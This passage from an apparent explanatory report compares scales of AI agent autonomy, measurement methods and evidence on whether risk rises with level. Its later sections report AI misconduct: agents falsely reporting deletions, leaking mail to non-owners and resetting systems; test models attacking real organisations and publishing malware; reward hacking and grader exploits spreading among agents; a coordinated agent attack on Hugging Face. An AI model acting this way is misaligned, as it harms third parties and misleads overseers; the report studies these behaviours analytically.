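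But once a level has legal consequences, companies have a reason to stay just below it. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that manufacturers become liable at level 3, and that many now favour "level 2+" systems, which can drive hands-free while the driver remains responsible. Cost, weak demand and slow regulation also held back level 3. Still, the "level 2+" label suggests that the official levels no longer captured a difference that mattered to buyers. If a law imposed duties only on agents that act without human approval, developers could similarly avoid those duties by adding an approval step that nobody performs carefully.

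The choice of scale should therefore depend on the question:

| Question | Most useful scale |
|---|---|
| Which parts of the program depend on the model, and can it run new code? | The five-level code scale |
| Does the computer suggest, ask, or act and report afterwards? | Sheridan and Verplank |
| Which parts of a job should we automate, and how far? | Parasuraman and colleagues |
| Who has to be ready to take over? | SAE International for cars; Mirsky for agents |
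| Is the AI assisting with the work or leading it? | Morris and colleagues |
| How do agents differ in reach, goals and range of tasks? | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
| What can the user still change during a run? | Feng and colleagues |

Whether fully autonomous agents exist depends on the scale. Lassiter and Bent wrote in 2026 that none were yet in operation. Feng and colleagues had already put Voyager and The AI Scientist at their top level in 2025, and the code scale's broad definition includes ordinary coding assistants. A rule or ban covering "fully autonomous agents" needs to specify which definition it uses.

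## How can an agent's level be measured?

Once a company has chosen a scale, evaluators can place its agent on it by reading the agent's code, testing the agent with a helper standing by, studying records of its use, or asking the people who work with it. These methods can give different results for the same agent because what the code permits, what the agent can do, and what its users let it do are different things.

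### Reading the code

Some evidence for the five-level code scale is easy to find, such as a `while` line or a function that runs commands. Cihon and colleagues also wanted to judge human oversight from code. They scored ten AutoGen applications on five attributes and listed the settings that reveal each one. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, describe an agent's impact, and the other three describe oversight. Docker, listed in the table, is a program that runs code inside a container.

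| Attribute | Where to look | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `code_execution_config` | Conversation only | Tools the developer prepared | Any code |
| Environment | `use_docker`, `browser_config` | Container with limits on internet, memory and computing | Container | Local computer and internet |
| Orchestration | Limits on replies or rounds | Fixed in advance | Flexible but finite | No set end |
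| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` | Asks after every step | Asks about when to stop | Never asks |
| Observability | Code for logs and displays | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Suppose the surfing company sets up its agent like this (the code is schematic):

```
surf_agent = create_agent(
    code_execution_config = {"use_docker": True},
    max_consecutive_auto_reply = 10,
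    human_input_mode = "TERMINATE")
start_logging("surf_log.db")
```

The agent gets the higher grade for actions because it can run code. The limit of ten replies, the `TERMINATE` setting and the log each get a middle grade. The environment is harder to grade, but middle seems right. The researchers' list of settings gives the lower grade to a container without a `browser_config`, but the written definition of that grade requires limits. AutoGen's containers can reach the internet by default, so the model's code could still contact any website.

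If the developer changes `"TERMINATE"` to `"NEVER"`, the agent's grade for human involvement goes up, although its model and tools stay the same. Code inspection therefore measures a design choice rather than capability. It also avoids the expense and risk of running the agent, and it could cover many public projects.

Five of the ten applications got the highest grade in all three categories: actions, environment and human involvement. They could run any code, had access to the internet and the local computer, and never consulted their user. But two of the five, AutoGen Studio and Composio, are platforms for building agents, so their grades reflect what the platforms permit, not how any particular agent works.

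Three researchers graded each application and agreed only moderately well, scoring 0.64 overall on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67) and lowest for actions (0.30). The low agreement on actions is a problem for the code scale, because its top level depends on that attribute. The listed settings can also miss a custom tool, such as the surfing agent's `run_command`, or a second library that the developer has added.

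Systems with several agents are also hard to grade. In an application called Dream Team, one part requires a person, while the parts that do the work run without one. The researchers' rules give mixed cases a middle grade, but their results list Dream Team as never consulting its user.

We learn little from even a correct grade about how an agent consults its user. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on which actions need approval. We also can't tell from the code whether users read what they approve.

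### Testing with a helper standing by

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but they want to measure how much involvement an agent needs from its user. They propose an "assisted evaluation", with a person or another AI available to help. The tester chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold, *T*. In the first round, the agent works without help. If it reaches *T*, it is at level 5, where the user only observes. If it falls short, the helper starts approving and rejecting actions, as a level 4 user would. The helper does more in each later round until the agent reaches *T*. The tester then uses the helper's notes to assign a level.

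This is a sketch without results, so the scores below are invented. The surfing agent handles 50 customer requests in each round, and *T* is 80%.

| Round | What the helper does | Requests completed (invented) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 27 of 50 (54%) | Below level 5 |
| 2 | Approves or rejects actions | 33 of 50 (66%) | Below level 4 |
| 3 | Also gives advice and preferences | 42 of 50 (84%) | Level 3 |

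The tester can stop after round 3. Testing a level 1 agent would take all five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and adding or removing help from there.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. With the same scores, the agent would be at level 4 if *T* were 65% and at level 5 if it were 50%. Chance also affects the result. If the agent's true success rate in round 3 is 84%, it would still complete fewer than 40 of 50 requests about one time in six, and the tester would then go on to round 4. Testers should therefore report the threshold and the number of tasks along with the level.

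The test measures the help an agent needs to do acceptable work, which may differ from the help it gets. It can detect a deliberate approval step. If the developer's code blocks every refund until somebody approves it, the agent will fail refund requests in round 1, however good its model is. But an agent also fails round 1 if it is bad at the work. The test puts the agent in the table at level 3, but the company could still run it unattended, and its staff would then be observers.

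This is awkward for Feng and colleagues, who want to keep autonomy separate from capability. The test seems more useful for deciding how closely to supervise an agent than for describing how autonomous it is.

It is also unclear what the helper should do if the agent never asks for help. Feng and colleagues say the evaluation should measure the involvement that an agent requests. But with models that rarely ask, like those Wan and colleagues tested, a helper who waited for questions would have little to do. If the helper stepped in unasked, the evaluation would instead measure how well the agent responds to correction.

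### Two numerical scores

Two groups published formulas for autonomy in 2026, and they measure nearly opposite things. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define it as the hardest class of task that an agent completes reliably:

Autonomy = max{*k* | *SR*(*k*) ≥ *H*}

Here *k* is a task's complexity, *SR*(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that complexity, and *H* is the success rate the user requires. To find *k*, the researchers group the clicks and keystrokes in a record of an agent's work into steps with a purpose, such as "adjust title fonts and sizes", and count the steps. In one of their examples, *H* is 80%, and an agent's success rate is lower than that when it has to program a whole learning algorithm. They recommend giving it smaller parts of the job instead.

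The formula can overstate an agent's autonomy if success doesn't fall steadily with complexity. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 76% of three-step tasks and 82% of four-step tasks. With *H* at 80%, its autonomy is 4, even though it falls short of that threshold on three-step tasks. This could happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that agents had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks. A safer rule would also require the agent to pass every easier class, which would give this agent an autonomy of 2.

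The steps are also a rough measure of difficulty. When the researchers had a language model compare tasks one level apart, it judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of cases.

A larger problem is that the score measures capability. Wang and colleagues themselves call it a capability boundary. If the surfing company gave its agent a better model, the score would probably rise, even if staff still had to approve every booking. The score can help the company decide which tasks to hand over, but it doesn't show which ones it already has.

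Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, leave success out entirely. They count the tasks in a run (*N*), the tasks that the agent created for itself (*N<sub>I</sub>*) and the tasks on which it consulted somebody (*N<sub>C</sub>*). From these they calculate an initiative rate, a consultation rate and an autonomy score:

- *IR* = *N<sub>I</sub>* / *N*
- *CR* = *N<sub>C</sub>* / *N*
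- *AS* = *w*<sub>1</sub> × *IR* + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (1 − *CR*), where the two weights add up to 1

Suppose the surfing company gives its agent one task, answering the passport message. The agent creates four more: checking the weather, the staff, the insurance and the rules on changing dates. It asks staff about one of the five. The initiative rate is 4/5 and the consultation rate is 1/5, so with equal weights the score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8.

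If the agent had split the same work into nine tasks of its own and still asked one question, the score would be 0.9, even though staff would have had as much say as before. The score also counts a question about a large refund the same as a question about how to greet the customer. It is therefore best for comparing runs of one system that divides its work consistently. This is close to the use Trumpler and colleagues intend, which is for companies to monitor a system for changes over time.

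The researchers tried the score in a simulation of four companies that pass beer from a factory to customers. A language model ran each company, and the researchers varied one company's instructions across five levels based partly on those of Feng and colleagues. Over 240 runs, the scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, but they averaged 0.83 and most were near the top. They acknowledge that this range is fairly narrow, so telling a model to consult more often may have only a weak effect on how often it does.

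Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The relationship was not statistically significant for the factory or the wholesaler. This fits the researchers' view that autonomy is separate from performance. But the simulated user approved every request without giving any information, so the experiment couldn't show whether consulting a knowledgeable person would have helped.

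### Watching what users allow

The same agent can have a lot of autonomy with one user and little with another, so some of the best evidence comes from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, some from its coding agent, Claude Code, and others from programs its customers had built.

One measure of autonomy is how long an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. In Claude Code, the median was about 45 seconds. The length of the longest runs changed much more than the median. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, during a period when the number of users doubled.

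Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth and didn't jump with each new model. It infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users may also have grown more trusting and ambitious. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* suggests that users need time to explore what each new model can do, in which case better models could still explain a gradual rise. The length of a run is also only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and a user may watch the screen for all 45 minutes.

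Approvals and interruptions also show how users oversee agents. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic's explanation is that people switch from approving each step to watching for problems. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions anyway.

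The agent also limits its own autonomy by asking for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on those complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. This differs from Wan and colleagues' result, perhaps because real users often leave things unclear. Anthropic can't tell whether the agent asked at the right moments.

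The researchers could see only individual tool calls from customers' programs. They had Claude rate nearly a million of these from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most were low-risk, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, but the true share is probably lower, because Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when no one was.

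The ratings are debatable. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while calls that independently traded cryptocurrency averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. A risk of 2.2 seems low for trades that could lose a lot of money, though Anthropic doesn't know whether the trades were real. It also suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from safety tests. Since Anthropic sells the agent and used its own model to rate the calls, similar studies by outsiders would be valuable.

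A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures more directly who decides. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and to attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The average was about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. A single autonomy score for these sessions would not show that users made most of the planning decisions while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out.

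By the summer, many users had stopped deciding on individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Where the checks were on, users approved 97% of requests, though they rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Nearly half of command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules would allow any Python program. A researcher who looked only at whether permission checks were on would overestimate how much these users supervised.

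Comparisons over time have since become harder because automatic approval no longer necessarily means that someone changed a setting. From 14 August, new sessions on most plans started in a mode where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action, unless the user or their company had set another default.

### Asking the people who work with agents

Usage records help little if nobody kept them or if the work is spread across many tools. A simpler method is to ask the people who worked with the agents how autonomous they were. *ZGCM-1* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes building a language model with AI agents helping at every stage, from cleaning data to deployment. Nine of the main contributors each rated the agents' autonomy in 11 types of task, giving 99 ratings.

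On their scale, an agent at level 1 assists with single steps, and at level 2 it carries out workflows that people have specified. At level 3, it adapts routine work but needs approval for consequential decisions. At level 4, it plans and carries out the work within objectives that people set, and at level 5, it also chooses the objectives. The table shows how many contributors gave each rating, the median, and the level the team then agreed on.

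| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median | Team's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and monitoring experiments | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Deployment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluating models | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Managing computing resources | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Writing low-level operations | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Acquiring data | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
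| Generating synthetic data | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cleaning data | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Designing training and inference software | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Designing the model's architecture | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Designing learning algorithms | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The agents' level varies by task. Nobody rated them above level 3 for designing the architecture or the learning algorithms, and almost everyone rated them level 4 for deployment. Calling them "level 3" overall would overstate their autonomy in design and understate it in deployment, which supports Bradshaw and colleagues' objection to assigning a single level to a whole machine.

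The exact levels are less certain. If the team had used the median, six tasks instead of two would be at level 4. The team treated the ratings as one input to a joint judgement, which is reasonable with nine people, but the final levels therefore don't follow from the ratings alone. The raters were also judging a way of working they had built themselves and were presenting as a success.

Contributors sometimes disagreed widely about the same task. For evaluating models, seven people chose level 4 and one chose level 1. They may have been thinking of different parts of the job, since an agent could run a standard test alone but need close direction to design a new one. If the surfing company surveyed its staff, it should ask for a recent example with each rating, to tell whether two people disagreed about the agent or had given it different work.

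## Do risks to people grow with the level?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as people hand over more control to agents. This is their main reason for concluding that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They based the claim on arguments in published material about agents. Since then, researchers have run experiments and AI companies have disclosed incidents that allow a partial test of the claim.

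### Sorting arguments under 14 values

The researchers collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and how they might help or harm people. Their sources included industry surveys, case studies of deployed systems and news articles. They looked for reasons people repeatedly gave for using agents, such as saving time, and identified 14 values for which the sources described a benefit, a risk or both. They then considered what happens to each value as the level of autonomy rises.

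They found three patterns. Some risks come from the underlying model, so they exist at every level. For instance, a model that states falsehoods can put one in a summary at level 1 or act on one at level 4. Autonomy amplifies other risks, such as privacy breaches, because people have less control over where their data goes. For some values, benefit and risk grow together. An agent that does more of an employee's work is more helpful, but it is also more likely to replace the employee. The main text of the paper assigns the values as follows:

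| As the level rises | Values with a risk inherited from the model | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Risk grows | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| Benefit and risk both grow | Equity, sustainability | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |

Risk grows for all 14 values, and for nine of them the researchers see no matching growth in benefit. The values overlap, so these counts are weaker support for their claim than they seem. For example, the researchers explain the growing risk under trust by pointing to problems with seven of the other values. If an agent leaks a customer's address, the leak could count under privacy, security, safety and trust.

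Some of the assignments are also debatable. In the main text, the researchers mark humanlikeness as a growing risk, yet explain that its benefits and risks are present at every level. An appendix marks it as a mixture of benefit and risk. The researchers call their list a starting point for ethical discussion, which seems right. Counting the rows in the table would imply a precision the list doesn't have.

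### Accuracy, security and efficiency at each level

The appendix describes how each value fares at all five levels. Here are three of them, in shortened form:

| Level | Accuracy | Security | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can easily check and fix factual errors | Access is highly restricted | Fast and predictable, but only for basic operations |
| 2 | A wrong choice is reversible and easy to trace | Several access points, all monitored | Tasks go to the right place, with some overhead |
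| 3 | Errors produce clear messages but may take expertise to fix | Tools give attackers several possible ways in | Tools run in parallel but may compete for resources |
| 4 | Errors compound and become harder to identify | Long chains of actions allow sophisticated attacks | Whole workflows improve, but debugging takes a lot of time |
| 5 | The agent acts on fictional scenarios that nobody can check or correct | An attacker could compromise the whole system | As much automation as possible, with unpredictable use of resources |

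The accuracy column fits the arithmetic of accumulated error up to level 4. Efficiency is less straightforward, because repairing an agent's mistakes can use up the time it saves. Suppose an agent saves staff 10 minutes on each request, but one request in 20 goes wrong and takes three hours to put right. Over 20 requests, staff save 200 minutes and spend 180 on the repair, a net gain of 20. If two requests go wrong, staff lose 160 minutes. Whether a higher level is more efficient therefore depends heavily on how often the agent is right, as the researchers acknowledge.

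The table describes the lower levels at their best and the top level at its worst. The appendix describes level 1 as completely predictable for a given input, although the main text says language models are highly inconsistent. A router's mistake is reversible only if the branch it picks does something reversible. At level 3, a valid call for the wrong day produces no error message. At level 5, people often can check the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tested every new version of its own code. If we compared a carelessly built router with a closely tested code agent, the columns could show the opposite trend.

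### Why the researchers see a break at level 5

Security gets worse at each level in the table. The researchers treat the last level differently because developers control which code an agent can reach at the first four levels but not at the last. In discussing safety, they add that the rules people write have a limited scope, and the agent can keep creating processes outside it.

The surfing site's developer might limit the messaging function to one email per customer per day. At level 4, this limit covers every email the agent can send, provided no other function sends mail. If the agent's own code can use the internet, it might send mail without the messaging function, and the limit would no longer protect customers.

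The rule still holds, however, if the code runs in a sandbox and can send mail only through the developer's function. The rule therefore breaks when an agent can act outside the functions that people have checked. A level 4 agent with a command line may also be able to do this.

Some of the paper's other examples don't require a high level of autonomy. In discussing flexibility, the researchers warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. A level 3 program could do that with a single call if its payment function had no limit.

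### What the analysis leaves out

The researchers don't count harms at any level, so they can't say how much more often a multi-step agent hurts somebody than a router does. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because agents at higher levels often use newer models, have access to more systems and do different work. If they caused more harm, we wouldn't know which of these differences was responsible.

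A simple formula shows what else matters:

Expected harm = *N* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

Here *N* is the number of decisions, *p* is the share that are harmful mistakes, *L* is the average loss from a mistake, and *r* is the share of mistakes that somebody reverses in time. The level can affect all four terms, but it isn't one of them.

Suppose a router decides 100,000 benefit claims and wrongly refuses 2% of them. Staff correct half of these mistakes in time, and each of the rest costs the claimant €500. The expected harm is 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × €500 = €500,000. Now suppose a code agent in a closed environment makes 100,000 attempts to sort old weather forecasts, fails 20% of the time, and wastes €1 of computing on each failure. The expected harm is €20,000. The router causes 25 times as much harm, although it is three levels lower and makes a tenth as many mistakes. These numbers are invented,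 but governments have already used simple programs for decisions like this.

### Simple programs that made costly decisions

In 2025, the US DOGE Service, a cost-cutting body, used ChatGPT to help decide which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. Staff gave ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to SDNY Blog. The grants it flagged included one to replace a museum's heating and air-conditioning system, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*.

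In May 2026, a federal judge ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional. They affected more than $100 million in funding, according to The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026). The court ordered the reinstatement of more than 1,400 grants, according to the law firm Feldesman's article *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*.

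ChatGPT only returned text, so this was a level 1 program that officials used as a router. The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. The court rejected this argument because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the answers made sense. A better model would have spared the museum, but it would still have applied a criterion the court found unconstitutional. The harm came mainly from the weight officials gave to the answers, which is a form of permission.

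Benefit systems show the same problem with more people affected. Michigan's automated system, MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its flags were wrong, and the state paid $20 million, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*. The false flags did so much damage because of the authority the state gave MiDAS. It was not a language model, so it is only an analogy for a level 2 program. In South Africa, the High Court found the automated vetting of a social grant unconstitutional, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

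The UK is testing something closer to a router. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a trial in which a machine learning model helps select benefit claims for review, while staff make every decision about payments. This is much safer than letting the model refuse claims, but being selected can still be stressful. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say only 21% of reviews find a payment error. They also say the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

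### What is left of the claim when other things are equal

We can compare how much money one customer's message could cost the surfing company at each level if its program always has the same model and refund function. We assume that each call refunds at most €100, the level 4 agent makes one call per step for up to 20 steps, and the company has 5,000 bookings. In the last column, the refund function also caps the total refunded for one message at €300.

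| Level | Largest loss without a total limit | Largest loss with a €300 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2, a branch that issues one refund | €100 | €100 |
| 3, one call | €100 | €100 |
| 4, up to 20 calls | €2,000 | €300 |
| 5, a program that goes through all the bookings | €500,000 | €300 |

A higher-level program can usually do everything a lower-level program with the same functions can, and often more, so its worst case is at least as bad. A higher level can make the worst case far worse, as the middle column shows, but a single limit on permissions can remove most of that difference.

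The average risk can rise or fall with the level. A level 3 program that looks at only one document may give a refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one. A level 4 agent can check the booking and the insurance terms first, so it may make fewer wrong refunds, but it may also repeat a mistake 20 times. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the task.

If capability, permissions, stakes and reversibility are equal, the defensible claim is that handing over more control does not improve the worst case and often makes it worse. This is narrower than the claim that risks to people rise with the level, but it still matters when the worst case is a death or an irreversible loss, because a better average may not compensate for that. The researchers partly allow for other factors, saying that the risks of semi-autonomous systems also depend on how complex the task is and how people are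 involved.

### Giving the same model tools

A few experiments come close to changing only the level of autonomy. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared chat with tool use in five freely downloadable models. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, with three versions of each request. The first was an ordinary chat message, the second gave the model tools, and the third gave it tools and pressed it harder to comply. A program then checked the model's tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as changing a record without authorisation.

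The researchers in effect moved each model from level 1 to level 3. The table shows the results for harmful requests under ordinary tool prompts. The middle columns cover all harmful requests, and the last column covers only those the model had refused in chat.

| Model | Did not refuse in chat | Made an unsafe call with tools | Refused in chat, but made an unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
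| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% |

The last column shows that a refusal in chat is weak evidence that a model will refuse to act. It doesn't show that tools make models more harmful overall, because it leaves out requests that a model accepted in chat but handled safely with tools. Three of the five models made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. But the two rates aren't quite comparable, because a bad answer is only text, while an unsafe call in a real system could move money or expose a patient's records. Command R's rate of unsafe calls was also low partly because it rarely called tools.

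The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the prompts for tool use name specific tools, so the wording changes along with the level. A more basic problem is that level and permissions rise together, since a program can't move from level 1 to level 3 without being given a function to call. The developer's instructions also had a large effect. Reminding Gemma about safety cut its rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% at the same level.

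*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a more troubling mismatch in six models. Sometimes a model refused a harmful request in its text reply while its tool call carried out the forbidden action. This happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety. Someone who read only the reply would think the model had refused. A level 1 program can't fail this way, so here the level does add a risk of its own.

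Systems with the same structure would have the same autonomy level, but their risks can differ widely depending on the model they use. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested four such systems, in which one agent hands harmful tasks to another that has tools. The system using a DeepSeek model made malicious tool calls in 65% of tasks, those using GPT and Gemini models did so in 35%, and the one using Claude made none.

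### Agents with a mailbox and a command line

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5, each in its own virtual machine. They had email accounts, a chat service, lasting memory and unrestricted use of a command line. They could also edit their own instructions. The paper presents eleven failures as case studies.

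The researchers placed these agents at level 2 of Mirsky's scale but wrote that the agents took actions appropriate to level 4. This mismatch describes the danger better than either level alone, because the agents' ability to act far exceeded their judgment.

In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to delete a confidential email. The agent had no function for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the whole local email setup, and did so once the researcher approved. It then reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still on the provider's server. The owner had to reinstall the setup by hand.

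The agent's level of autonomy explains this harm best. If it had been limited to a fixed set of functions that included neither deletion nor a reset, it could only have refused or asked its owner. Its actual response was the kind of unforeseen action that Mitchell and colleagues worry about at level 5. The case also shows that approval offers little protection if it comes from the wrong person.

In another case, an agent gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the contents of nine. The agent's permissions explain this leak better than its level does. It could read the whole mailbox and would take requests from people its owner hadn't authorised. A level 3 program with one function for reading mail could have leaked the same messages.

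People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features that would have let them work unprompted, so long unsupervised runs were not the main problem. The agents also behaved well in some tests. One repeatedly refused to forge the sender of an email. Bau Lab (2026), which hosts the study's website, counts six of the 16 published cases as ones where the agents acted correctly.

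The researchers were looking for failures and didn't try to estimate how common they are. They also didn't compare the agents with simpler programs that had the same mailbox access. The study shows that such agents can fail seriously, but we can't use it to estimate how quickly risk rises from one level to the next.

### When tests reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

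The models responded differently to signs that their surroundings were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the internet was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real.

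Anthropic identified biased reasoning and recklessness in the models' behaviour. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The autonomy level and access were the same, so the difference comes from the models' behaviour. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real setting could be lower. It could also be higher, since nobody has tested it.

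Permissions, including access given by mistake, best explain the incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model would probably have made such harm less common, but closing the connection would have prevented all four.

The agents' level of autonomy made these incidents possible, because a program that only prints text can't attack anyone. But it doesn't explain why they were so rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and it found three of the four incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The review missed the fourth, so the true rate was somewhat higher.

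### When the company changes and the level doesn't

The five-level scale grades one agent at a time, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much this can miss. In 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected every correct solution. The instructions forbade workarounds. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test.

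When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model, tools and rule were the same throughout. The level was also the same, because every agent wrote and tested code, which is level 5 under the broad definition.

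However, the jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the team instructions also said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents (44%) cheated with that sentence in their instructions, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Seeing a cheat still had a very large effect. In a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats on view, a single one raised cheating by the same model from 44% to 96%.

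Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw one copied it. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed that it had.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

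Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible to it. This may not hold in every setting, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In Vaid's experiments, the model's behaviour best explains the cheating, and that behaviour depended on what other agents had done. The surfing company could find that its agent nearly always follows the rules when tested alone but behaves very differently once connected to other agents.

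The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a similar case at Google DeepMind. A group of 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems and solved 37 correctly in just under an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through the group's shared library, and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Again, the level stayed the same while the behaviour changed. Import AI's account doesn't include a comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than Vaid's experiments about what caused the change.

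The most serious case of this kind did reach the outside world. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately took part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face. The models' behaviour seems to be the best explanation, because agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Stronger isolation might have prevented the harm, but nobody had given the agents permission for the attack.

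It is less clear how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they came across the group. If so, the group may have attracted agents that were already misbehaving as well as corrupted others, and Vaid's rates would be a poor guide to how many agents would have behaved well alone.

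## How can people keep control of agents at the higher levels?

The usual way to keep control of an agent is to have a person approve its actions or watch it work, which is often called keeping a human in the loop. This helps only if the person would notice a bad action and stop it. Users of one coding agent approved 97% of its requests, which could mean that nearly all the requests were fine or that hardly anyone was checking. To find out which, researchers have to include some bad requests and see who catches them.

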